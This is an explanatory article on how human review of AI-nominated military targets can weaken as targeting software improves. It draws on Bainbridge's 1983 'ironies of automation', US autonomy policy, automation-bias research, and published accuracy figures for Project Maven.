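# Ironies of automation in AI-assisted targeting

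## What the human check on a machine-nominated target consists of

In AI-assisted targeting, software finds and proposes targets in war, and a person decides whether to strike them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists the United States, Israel and Ukraine among the countries that have used such software in combat. The best-known examples are the American Maven Smart System and Israel's Lavender, which the Israeli army has used to pick out suspected fighters in Gaza.

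The main safeguard is the human check, in which a person approves or rejects the targets the software proposes. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge used the term "ironies of automation" for a problem that applies directly to this check. As a machine becomes more reliable, its human supervisor may become less able to catch the mistakes that remain.

A target nomination is a person, object or place that a system or an analyst proposes as a target before anyone approves a strike. An example is a shed on the edge of a town that an armed group may be using to store rocket launchers. How many errors a reviewer can catch depends on the information available to them, which changes as the nomination moves up the chain of command.

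### From sensor data to an approved strike

The Pentagon updated its targeting doctrine in 2026, and the *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) lists a matching revision of the U.S. Air Force's manual. The basic targeting sequence is much older, and other Western forces follow a similar one under different names.

A detection model scans imagery, usually from a drone or a satellite. When it detects a truck parked beside a shed, for example, it draws a box around the truck and attaches a label and a confidence score. The analyst sees the box, the label and the image, but mostly not the rest of the imagery, because the model is used to spare people from reviewing it. If the model drew no box around the children's bicycles by the back door, nothing on the screen draws the analyst's attention to them.

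Someone then has to decide what the shed is. US rules of engagement commonly require "positive identification", meaning reasonable certainty that the object is a legitimate military target. Software helps by collecting other traces, such as a phone that has visited both the shed and a known launch site, an informant's report that names the street, or an intercepted call. The analyst gets a list of links, sometimes with a score, and can open the items behind them if time and security clearance allow. However, the links may share an origin. If an older report was based on the same drone footage, the two are not independent sources, and the list does not always show this.

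The result goes into an intelligence file, which US forces call a target folder. It holds the coordinates, a description of the shed's function, the reason for attacking it and notes on what stands nearby. Software can fill in many of these fields, draft the description and propose a weapon. Other intelligence staff then vet the file. They are supposed to go back to the evidence, but in practice they start from a finished document, which looks the same whether its claims rest on yesterday's imagery or on an entry copied forward from years ago. Kahn and colleagues note that when present-day AI errs, it often produces plausible but false output, with no obvious failure to alert the reader.

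Legal and collateral-damage review comes next. Staff compare the location with a list of protected sites such as hospitals and schools. Software then estimates collateral damage by drawing the expected blast and fragment radius of a chosen bomb on a map, counting the buildings inside it and estimating how many people are in them at that hour. The reviewer sees the circle and the estimate, and can check how the estimate changes with a smaller bomb or a later hour. The population figure often comes from general tables, so it will not include a family that moved in last week. A military lawyer advises on whether the shed, as the file describes it, is a lawful target. Checking that the description is true is mainly the intelligence staff's job, and a lawyer who has only the file is badly placed to do it.

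The nomination finally goes to the commander with authority to approve the strike. The commander sees a summary made up of a picture, a paragraph, the collateral figure, the lawyer's advice, and the nomination's place in a queue that software may have ranked. The commander therefore has less raw evidence than the people below and relies on them having examined it. After approval, the pilot or drone operator may still see something wrong and abort. Damage assessment after the strike mostly establishes whether the bomb hit the shed and what it did there, and may not reveal whether the shed ever held launchers.

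The time available for these checks varies enormously. Staff prepare a deliberate target in advance and put it on a list. Its file may take days, weeks or longer, and a doubtful reviewer can ask for fresh imagery or another source. A fleeting target turns up during operations, for instance a launcher that has just fired and will drive off within minutes. A handful of people then answer the same questions together while watching a live feed, with a thin file or none. Software is most useful in that case because it is fast, but there is also the least opportunity to check it against anything else. With a deliberate target, the risk is that a file that was correct when an analyst wrote it may be out of date by the day of the strike.

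### Decision support, autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

The software in this example is an AI decision-support system: it proposes or ranks targets or actions and leaves the approval to a person. An autonomous weapon system works without that approval. The Pentagon defined it in 2012, in a text the Federation of American Scientists reproduced at the time, as a weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman gave Schogol, a reporter at the military news site Task & Purpose, the example of a weapon that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a claim from June 2026 that ten Ukrainian drones, cut off from their communications link, found and attacked Russian soldiers using onboard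 AI.

The difference between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon is clear on paper, but it narrows when the human reviewer approves nearly everything. A nominal check is a human check that is formally present but rejects few or none of the wrong nominations. A system with a nominal check produces much the same strikes as an autonomous weapon would, after a short delay.

The main US policy in this area is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the department's summary, a system must also have shown adequate performance and reliability under realistic conditions, and those who authorize or operate it must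 do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

The requirement depends mostly on the word "appropriate", which the department chose because it is loose. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it "a flexible term", with no fixed level that suits every case. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the reissue kept the ambiguous phrase from 2012 instead of clarifying it. Allies have chosen similar wording. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education site, lists the American wording alongside the British "context-appropriate human involvement" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies how many minutes the human check must take or what share of errors it must catch.

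The directive has a larger gap for nominated targets, because it does not apply to autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that only assembles a list of sheds therefore appears to fall outside the policy, however much the eventual strike depends on the list. Some members of Congress want to close the gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, out of concern about AI-generated target lists. The Senate committee's draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

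On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and called for yearly reviews afterwards (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would protect troops and civilians if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment. He also asked about targeting recommendations from decision-support systems (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon had not published a revised directive by the end of the month, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post report.

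Other signs suggest a looser rule. In the same Washington Post report, sources familiar with closed talks in Geneva said that American and Russian diplomats had cut from a draft UN text on autonomous weapons a provision that a person should check AI-selected targets before a strike. The revised US targeting doctrine also allows for future systems that initiate action themselves under human supervision, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. A Pentagon official said that no system now in use selects and strikes targets by itself.

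The law of armed conflict applies even if the directive changes. Article 57 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimize harm to civilians. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. States commonly read "feasible" as what is practicable in the circumstances, so a reviewer who has three weeks must check more than one who has three minutes.

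### Terms for describing the check

Six terms recur in the research on people who supervise machines. The examples in the table use 1,000 buildings that a system has nominated as weapons stores.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | The share of a system's nominations that are correct | 900 of the 1,000 buildings really are weapons stores: 90% |
| Catch rate | The share of wrong nominations that the reviewer rejects | The reviewer turns down 40 of the 100 wrong buildings: 40% |
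| Approval rate | The share of all nominations that reviewers approve | The reviewer approves the 900 correct buildings and 60 wrong ones: 96% |
| Automation bias | Following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it | An analyst accepts the label "weapons store" although the image plainly shows a bakery |
| Complacency | Checking a machine less than its error rate warrants, usually after long experience of its being right | After two quiet months the analyst stops opening the source images |
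| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting a machine's correct advice out of distrust | An officer who remembers one bad nomination turns down a real weapons store |

Precision counts only the targets a system nominated, so a system that nominates ten obvious depots and overlooks five hundred others has perfect precision. Judging whether a nomination is correct also requires a standard. A building that stored weapons in March and houses refugees in June is a wrong nomination in June, even if every item in its file was once true.

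Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, where a person acts on bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came. Approving the bakery as a target is an error of commission, while overlooking the bicycles behind the shed is an error of omission. A review that consists of approving or rejecting nominations is poorly suited to preventing errors of omission.

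Kahn and colleagues define automation bias broadly enough to include reduced monitoring, which is complacency. The two are worth distinguishing. Complacency concerns how carefully someone checks, and it can go on for months without consequence while the machine happens to be right. Automation bias shows up only when the machine is wrong, so a unit can be in serious trouble before it has made an error.

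Algorithm aversion is not simply automation bias in reverse. Kahn and colleagues point out that someone can be free of automation bias without being averse to algorithms. Over many nominations, one reviewer can show both faults, approving a bakery wrongly nominated as a target and later rejecting a real depot.

### What a 99% approval rate can mean

Outsiders rarely learn a system's precision or its reviewers' catch rate. The approval rate is easier to come by, because it takes only a log of decisions, and it is tempting to read a very high one as proof of rubber-stamping. The arithmetic does not allow that. If reviewers approve every correct nomination, then

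approval rate = 1 − (1 − precision) × catch rate.

If reviewers never refuse a correct nomination, a 99% approval rate means that the share of nominations that are wrong, multiplied by the share of those errors that reviewers catch, equals 1%. It doesn't determine either share separately. If reviewers sometimes refuse correct nominations, even more combinations are possible. In each row below, reviewers approve 990 of 1,000 nominations.

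| Precision | Wrong nominations | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Catch rate | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 90 |
| 90% | 100 | 1 | 9 | 1% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 1 |

The top row shows an excellent system with a perfect check. In the second row, the reviewers reject only wrong targets, so an audit of the rejections would suggest good judgment, but they still approve 90 wrong ones. The third row shows the average result of rejecting ten nominations at random. In the bottom row, the system makes only one mistake, but the reviewers approve it and reject ten real targets. A low approval rate is no better as evidence, since a reviewer who rejected a third of nominations at random would appear very strict.

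The meaning of an approval rate also depends on the stage at which it is measured. If analysts and vetting staff have already rejected 300 doubtful files, a commander who approves 99% of the rest may be the last step in a working check. If the software sends its nominations straight to the commander, a 99% approval rate means that people rejected only 1% of them.

Telling these cases apart requires finding out which nominations were wrong without relying on the reviewer, for example by having a second team work from raw evidence or by investigating after the strike. This requires monitoring after a system is deployed, which is not assured. The U.S. Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. Three of the ten officials did not know whether their project would be continuously monitored after deployment,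 according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

The lower rows may become more common as the machines get better. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. But a more precise system also gives its reviewers fewer wrong nominations to miss, and ten uncaught mistakes may do less harm than a hundred of which reviewers catch half. The open questions are whether the human check weakens as machine perception improves,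 and whether that matters if the total number of wrong strikes still falls.

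## Bainbridge's 1983 argument and how far it fits targeting

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. In a plant's control room, automatic equipment runs the process and an operator stands by in case something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that this arrangement gives the operator a job that people do badly, and that the job gets harder as the equipment gets better.

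In Bainbridge's account, a designer who thinks the operator is unreliable and inefficient automates as much of the work as possible and leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks may have little to do with one another, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them. Usually the operator has to monitor the equipment and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced.

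Monitoring is hard because so little happens. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies, going back to Mackworth's in 1950, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch on a nearly uneventful display for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators do not look closely at equipment that has run acceptably for a long time. A classic way to hold their attention is to make them keep a written log, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

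Taking over is hard because skill fades. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. After a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. Takeover also tends to come when something is wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Knowledge of the plant fades too, and Bainbridge held that people develop it only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. She reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running plants manually, which later generations would never acquire.

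She called another problem more serious, writing that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The computer takes more factors into account and works faster, so the operator cannot follow it in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. When the two disagree, it is unclear why anyone should side with the operator.

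### Bainbridge's remedies

Bainbridge proposed ways to make automation work better rather than a return to manual control. She recommended alarms for rare events that someone must notice quickly, with alarms on those alarms if necessary. She wanted automatic equipment to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault hides it until it is out of control. Operators could preserve their skills by running the process by hand for a short period in each shift or practising on a simulator. Because unforeseen faults can't be simulated, she thought the training should teach general strategies.

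Bainbridge argued that if a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even when that is technically less efficient. Armies would give up the most by adopting this remedy, because speed is a large part of why they buy targeting software. She also warned against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

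### A failing plant and a queue of nominations

Bainbridge's argument about taking over from automation fits targeting poorly. A plant operator who takes over has to steer a process that is already going wrong, while a reviewer who doubts a nomination can simply reject it. Rejection corresponds to shutting down a plant easily and at low cost, the easiest case Bainbridge considered. It takes no fine manual skill, and the reviewer need not have followed earlier nominations. Nominations are separate decisions, so a reviewer can also set one aside and ask a colleague.

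This has limits. Rejecting a real launcher can do harm, because it leaves the launcher free to fire again. If jamming cuts off the software, staff have to find targets themselves, which is a full takeover. Some of the operator's background knowledge also has an equivalent in targeting. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Similarly, an analyst who has watched one town for weeks may know that the truck beside the shed delivers bread, while an analyst who sees single nominations from forty towns will not.

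Monitoring also differs, because the plant operator sits through long stretches in which nothing happens, while the reviewer must decide on every nomination. For the reviewer, the rare event is a wrong nomination among many correct ones. Bainbridge's remark about the log fits this better than her point about the half-hour limit, because a reviewer can complete every field of an approval form without taking in the image next to it. Psychologists have tested in the laboratory how well people catch such rare errors.

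How far the impossible task applies depends on why the military wants the software. *Sensing the Threat* (2026), from the American think tank SCSP, reports that early machine vision was so sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain that it strengthened analysts' belief that only people could read complex scenes. Where a military uses detection software mainly to cover more imagery, a reviewer with a clear picture and enough time may still judge an individual building better than the software does, and Bainbridge's dilemma does not arise. The dilemma arises when a nomination rests on more data than anyone can read, as with a score computed from the movements of thousands of phones, and the reviewer can only ask whether the answer looks plausible.

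Imagery work may be moving in that direction. At a July 2026 event described in USGIF's *Mission Focus*, Gina Hurtado of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, said that models now detect far more objects than analysts can validate. She proposed that one model detect objects, a second validate the detections, and analysts review only the higher-confidence results.

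The second model is an alarm on an alarm, and it raises Bainbridge's question of who would notice if it failed. Two models trained on similar imagery could easily make the same mistake. Analysts would also see only the results least likely to be wrong, so they would get little practice in rejecting any, and they would not see the objects the models had discarded.

### Whether imagery analysts lose skill

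According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, military analysts' workflows now include automatic object detection by computer vision from the Maven project. If analysts learn to read imagery by searching it, they get less practice when software searches it first.

Sasha Muth, NGA's deputy director of human development, voiced this fear in general terms in April 2026. She said her biggest fear was losing a lot of expertise within five years, because the agency had automated the work through which people came to understand their tradecraft. She was speaking at a human-resources forum and partly about human-resources staff, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA taking cautious approach to AI adoption in human resources* (2026), so this is weak evidence about people who read satellite images. CyberScoop's *Spy agency officials say job loss anxiety, moving fast ‘safely’ among top*, on the same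 panel, adds that the agency was still working out when and how analysts should use AI. By June, all NGA staff had to take training in AI and data management, according to Defense One's *Want to join NGA?* (2026). Bainbridge's remedy was practice at working without the software, which is different from this training in using it.

The opposing argument is that software could free analysts for harder, less familiar work. Lopez reported in *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown* that Susan Kalweit, then NGA's director of analysis, said analysts might spend as much as half their time on familiar activity in places where everyone was already looking. Bainbridge would reply that removing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. An analyst may need to have seen thousands of ordinary trucks to recognise an odd one.

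Analysts still get some practice. SpaceNews quotes an NGA official who said that analysts annotate imagery all day to produce training data for the models. They therefore still look at raw images, although drawing a box around a truck is a narrower skill than deciding what a shed is for. Speakers at the USGIF event rejected the idea that AI erodes critical thinking and said that it makes the skill more valuable. AI could do both, since people can lose a skill while demand for it rises.

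None of this measures how well analysts read imagery unaided before and after they started using the software. The nearest measurements come from colonoscopy, where software draws boxes around suspected polyps on live video. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed a study in which doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics adopted the software and 22.4% afterwards. Because the study was a before-and-after comparison, other changes may explain the drop, and Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs testing.

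A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% after its removal. The experienced doctors' rates hardly changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. With so few doctors, each aiming for only about 100 examinations per phase, the trial could have missed a moderate loss or one that takes years to develop.

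There is also some evidence against the worry about later generations. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with the software scored better on quality measures when they later worked independently. The study was retrospective and covered six doctors.

AI assistance probably threatens skill less in colonoscopy than in targeting. The doctor still steers the camera and looks at the whole picture, whether or not the software has drawn a box on it, and so keeps practising. An analyst who opens only the images the software has flagged loses more of that practice. This evidence makes skill loss among imagery analysts plausible, but nobody has shown it, and the Norwegian result suggests that it is not inevitable.

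### What reviewers learn after a strike

Targeting provides worse feedback than the plants Bainbridge described. She noted that people controlling a process by hand often see the results within seconds and correct their own errors. A doctor who removes a polyp can send it to a laboratory to check the diagnosis. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* lists the steps of the military targeting cycle as deciding, detecting, delivering and assessing. A reviewer ought to learn in the last step whether the decision was correct.

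A reviewer who approved a strike on a shed full of garden tools may never learn of the mistake, because damage assessment mostly records whether the bomb hit. The blast destroys much of the evidence of what was inside, and the attacker may have nobody on the ground to look. If neighbours or journalists say that the dead were civilians, their account may reach a press office or an investigating team months later, when the reviewer has moved to another post. A wrongly rejected nomination leaves even less evidence, because the building is not struck.

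Correct approvals are easier to recognise than wrong ones. Ammunition in a real weapons store may explode after the bomb does, and a launcher is visible on the drone feed. The feedback reviewers get is therefore likely to make the system look better than it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 buildings, 60 of the reviewer's 960 approvals were wrong. If the force strikes all 960 and investigators later identify one in twenty of the wrong ones, reviewers hear of three mistakes, which suggests an error rate of about 0.3% when the true rate is just over 6%. The one-in-twenty figure is invented, and the real one is not public.

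Wrong impressions of this kind tend to persist. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point out in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that people trust a system more as they see it being right, and may trust it less when they see it make mistakes. Reviewers who seldom see a system's mistakes therefore have little reason to revise their trust.

### Testing reviewers, and trusting a reliable machine

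An army has options that a plant with one night-shift operator lacks. It can replace reviewers every half hour, give the same nomination to two people separately, or include files it knows are wrong to see who catches them. Rotation should help with fatigue, but it does nothing for a reviewer who has never encountered a wrong nomination.

Planted files are more promising, because they give reviewers some of the feedback that strikes do not. They also avoid most of Bainbridge's objection to artificial failures, because the software works as before and reviewers who know about the tests have no reason to think it is getting worse. Their weakness is the one she saw in simulators, which is that testers can plant only the errors they have thought of. A reviewer who spots a hospital labelled as a depot might still miss that a family moved into a target building last week.

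A more basic objection is that a machine that is rarely wrong deserves trust. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots launching from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle better than they can and manual corrections make crashes more likely. Kahn concludes that putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself make it safer and sometimes adds risk.

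The carrier example is a good one, but trust in the flight computer rests on a record of a great many launches, and everyone on deck sees within seconds whether each one has worked. Nobody has a comparable record for target nominations if most of the errors stay hidden. The targeting system may deserve as much trust as the flight computer, but its reviewers cannot know. Even on the carrier, the flight manual tells the pilot to monitor the launch closely.

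Bainbridge's premise that an operator must take over a running process mostly does not apply to targeting. Rare errors remain hard to notice, though rotation and testing can help. The impossible task she describes applies to nominations that rest on too much data to inspect, and less to those that rest on a clear picture of a building. Her premise about feedback applies most strongly. Without feedback, an army cannot tell how well its software or its reviewers are performing, which undermines the other checks.

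### Complacency, automation bias and justified reliance

Researchers have since divided the monitoring problem into complacency and automation bias. Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance the "misuse" of automation and wrote that it can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. For years, researchers mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) brought the studies together in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, they traced both problems to excessive trust. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed for their attention. Bainbridge cited an older, contrasting observation by Sinaiko that operators let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do and overrode it more when they were busy.

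The boundary between complacency and automation bias is also unsettled. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues use "automation bias" for human errors that follow wrong advice from the machine and "complacency" for those that follow missing advice. Under that scheme, overlooking the unflagged bicycles behind the shed is complacency, whereas the older definition counts it as an omission error, a form of automation bias. Under either definition, a military can catch careless checking early by logging whether reviewers open the source images.

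Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a machine can be rational, particularly when it reliably and significantly outperforms people on something they cannot check, or cannot check in a reasonable time. They speak of automation bias only when someone with the expertise of the role could have recognised contradictory evidence with proper effort. They call the bias weak when the person never looks at that evidence, as when an analyst approves a strike on the bakery without opening its image. They consider this close to complacency and potentially negligent. The bias is strong when the person looks at the evidence and follows the machine anyway, as when an analyst sees the bread ovens and still approves the strike.

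A sceptic could reply that the second analyst may be reasonable, since someone unsure of what they see should perhaps defer to a machine that is nearly always right. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust should be judged by the system's actual performance, however confident the person feels. They draw on an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI help. In 67 cases the experts dropped their own assessment for the AI's, which improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times.

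Those 67 cases suggest that the machine's overall accuracy matters less than its accuracy when the person sees evidence against it. Suppose that 95% of nominations are correct, and that a reviewer who opens the image sees something that contradicts the file in 60% of the wrong nominations and 2% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 nominations, 30 wrong ones and 19 correct ones would have a visible contradiction. The system would be wrong in 61% of the cases where the reviewer sees a problem, so its overall accuracy is a poor reason to ignore the ovens.

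If precision rises to 99% and the reviewer is unchanged, contradictions appear in 6 wrong nominations and about 20 correct ones, so the system is wrong in only about 23% of these cases. Deferring to it is now more likely to be right than overruling it. This illustrates Bainbridge's impossible task, because the better the machine, the less a reviewer's doubt counts against it. But a reviewer who defers in these cases still approves attacks with nearly a one-in-four chance of hitting the wrong building. Article 52 of the First Additional Protocol requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a normally civilian object such as a house or school is not in military use. Jovchevski and colleagues similarly argue on ethical grounds that when lives are at stake, a system's general reliability is not a sufficient justification, and the person approving must have reasons that concern the particular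 case.

People sometimes defer to software for reasons other than trust. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment software predicted behaviour well but preferred to use it because it reduced their own professional risk. An officer who rejects a building nominated as a target may likewise have to explain the refusal if a rocket is later fired from it, while few people will ask about an approval.

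Jovchevski and colleagues also don't count errors caused by lack of time as automation bias. They cite reports that Israeli analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on a target nominated by Lavender. They argue that if the analysts had no reasonable opportunity to verify a target or to act on what they found, the resulting deaths are examples of wrongful use of the system. That shifts much of the blame from the analysts to whoever set the pace.

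## How wrong approvals change with machine accuracy, catch rate and volume

Whoever sets the pace of review also decides how many nominations reach the reviewers. That volume matters as much to the number of mistakes as the quality of the software or the care of the people checking it. The three combine in one formula:

wrong approvals = nominations × (1 − precision) × (1 − catch rate).

The number of wrong nominations is the total number of nominations multiplied by (1 − precision), and reviewers approve a share of those equal to (1 − catch rate). The inputs in the worked examples below are invented.

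### When better software outweighs a weaker check

Suppose software nominates 1,000 buildings and 10% of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of the errors reject 60 wrong buildings and approve 40. A later version also nominates 1,000 buildings, but only 1% are wrong. Its reviewers, who now rarely see an error, catch just 20%, so they reject 2 of the 10 wrong buildings and approve 8. Wrong approvals fall by four fifths even though reviewers catch a much smaller share of the errors.

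The gain disappears if the army uses the better software to process more targets. With five times as many nominations, wrong approvals return to 40, and with ten times as many they reach 80. Such growth is conceivable. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, cites an official's estimate that language models made US targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Faster targeting makes a similar increase in strikes possible, though not certain.

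Reviewers also reject some correct nominations. The table assumes that they do so 5% of the time.

| Nominations | Share wrong | Catch rate | Wrong ones approved | Correct ones rejected | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 60% | 40 | 45 | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 8 | 50 | 0.8% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 20% | 40 | 248 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 20% | 80 | 495 | 0.8% |

An army in the bottom row could truthfully say that the share of its strikes hitting the wrong building had fallen by more than 80%, even though it was hitting twice as many wrong buildings as before. The share better measures how well the army chooses targets, but the people living near those targets have more reason to care about the number of wrong buildings hit.

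The formula also limits how much a weakening check can increase wrong approvals. Reviewers who catch 60% of errors let 40% through, so if they stopped checking altogether, wrong approvals would rise by a factor of 2.5. Software that makes a tenth as many errors more than makes up for that. The possible increase is larger when reviewers start with a high catch rate. Reviewers who catch 95% of the errors in the first row approve only 5 wrong buildings, and moving to the better software with a 20% catch rate would raise the number to 8. At constant volume, Bainbridge's irony therefore leads to more wrong strikes only where the old check was very good or the software improved only a little.

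The growth in volume causes most of the harm. Once the catch rate has fallen to 20%, a further fall can add few wrong approvals. If 5,000 nominations left reviewers so little time that they caught no errors, wrong approvals would rise from 40 to 50.

In the first row, reviewers prevent 60 wrong strikes but also reject 45 real targets. In the second, they prevent 2 and reject about 50, or roughly 25 real targets for each wrong strike avoided. This ratio overstates the harm done by the check, because staff can renominate a real weapons store next week with better evidence, but nobody can undo a strike on a family home. A commander who sees only the totals will miss this difference and be tempted to drop the check. The value of a weak check depends on how one weighs rejected real targets against wrong strikes.

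### Why precision does not stay fixed

Precision depends on how common real targets are as well as on the software, although the table treats it as a property of the software alone. Suppose a detector finds 90% of rocket launchers and mistakes 1% of ordinary trucks for launchers. On a military road with 100 launchers and 1,000 ordinary trucks, it flags 90 launchers and 10 trucks, a precision of 90%. In a city with 10 launchers and 10,000 trucks, the same detector flags 9 launchers and 100 trucks, a precision of about 8%. Precision can fall sharply during a war with no change in the software, because an enemy that has lost most of its launchers has fewer left to find among the same number of trucks.

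Raising the volume can also lower precision, because the easiest way to get more nominations is to accept detections with lower confidence scores. If the most confident 1,000 nominations are 99% correct and the next 4,000 are 95% correct, 210 of the 5,000 are wrong. With a catch rate of 20%, reviewers would approve 168 of the wrong ones, rather than the 40 in the table. The precision an army measured on its first thousand targets may therefore be higher than that of the system it now runs.

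### Published accuracy of target recognition

Most public information about the accuracy of fielded target recognition concerns Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by searching drone video for people and vehicles and later produced the Maven Smart System. Much of this information comes from one reporter, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, who published a book on the programme in 2026. Reviews of the book and interviews with her repeat her findings, so they do not independently confirm them.

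The earliest figures for Project Maven appear to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a Defense One report that the first algorithm, a week into combat trials in the Middle East, identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, writes that more than half of Maven's detections were incorrect in early use with special operators in Somalia. The settings differed, but both figures could be true of a single system. If a video shows 100 people and the software marks 80 of them along with 90 trees, it has found 80% of the people, but 53% of its marks are wrong. "Accuracy" in press reports can mean either the share of people found or the share of marks that are correct, and only the second resembles precision.

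In Somalia the marks also flickered, because the software assessed each video frame separately and might detect an object in one and miss it in the next. The analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the software, according to *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Manson (Hendrix, 2026). In the terms used earlier, their decision looks like algorithm aversion, but it was largely sound judgment because most of the detections were wrong.

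The models' accuracy varied with terrain. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the book, models had a 70% success rate in Afghanistan but 30% in the Philippines, where people moved against green jungle instead of dusty ground. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms struggled with snow and with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. The team gathered new satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight, Manson says in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*. Retraining helped, but it requires labelled pictures of the new conditions, and a single algorithm might need 10,000 of them.

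Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, against 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The corps had started with an easier task. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which a program searched satellite pictures and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target, and soldiers confirmed it before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. Several people had time to look at one obvious tank, which is close to ideal for a human check.

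Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* gives a figure of under 30% for desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. It also lists foliage and decoys as obstacles.

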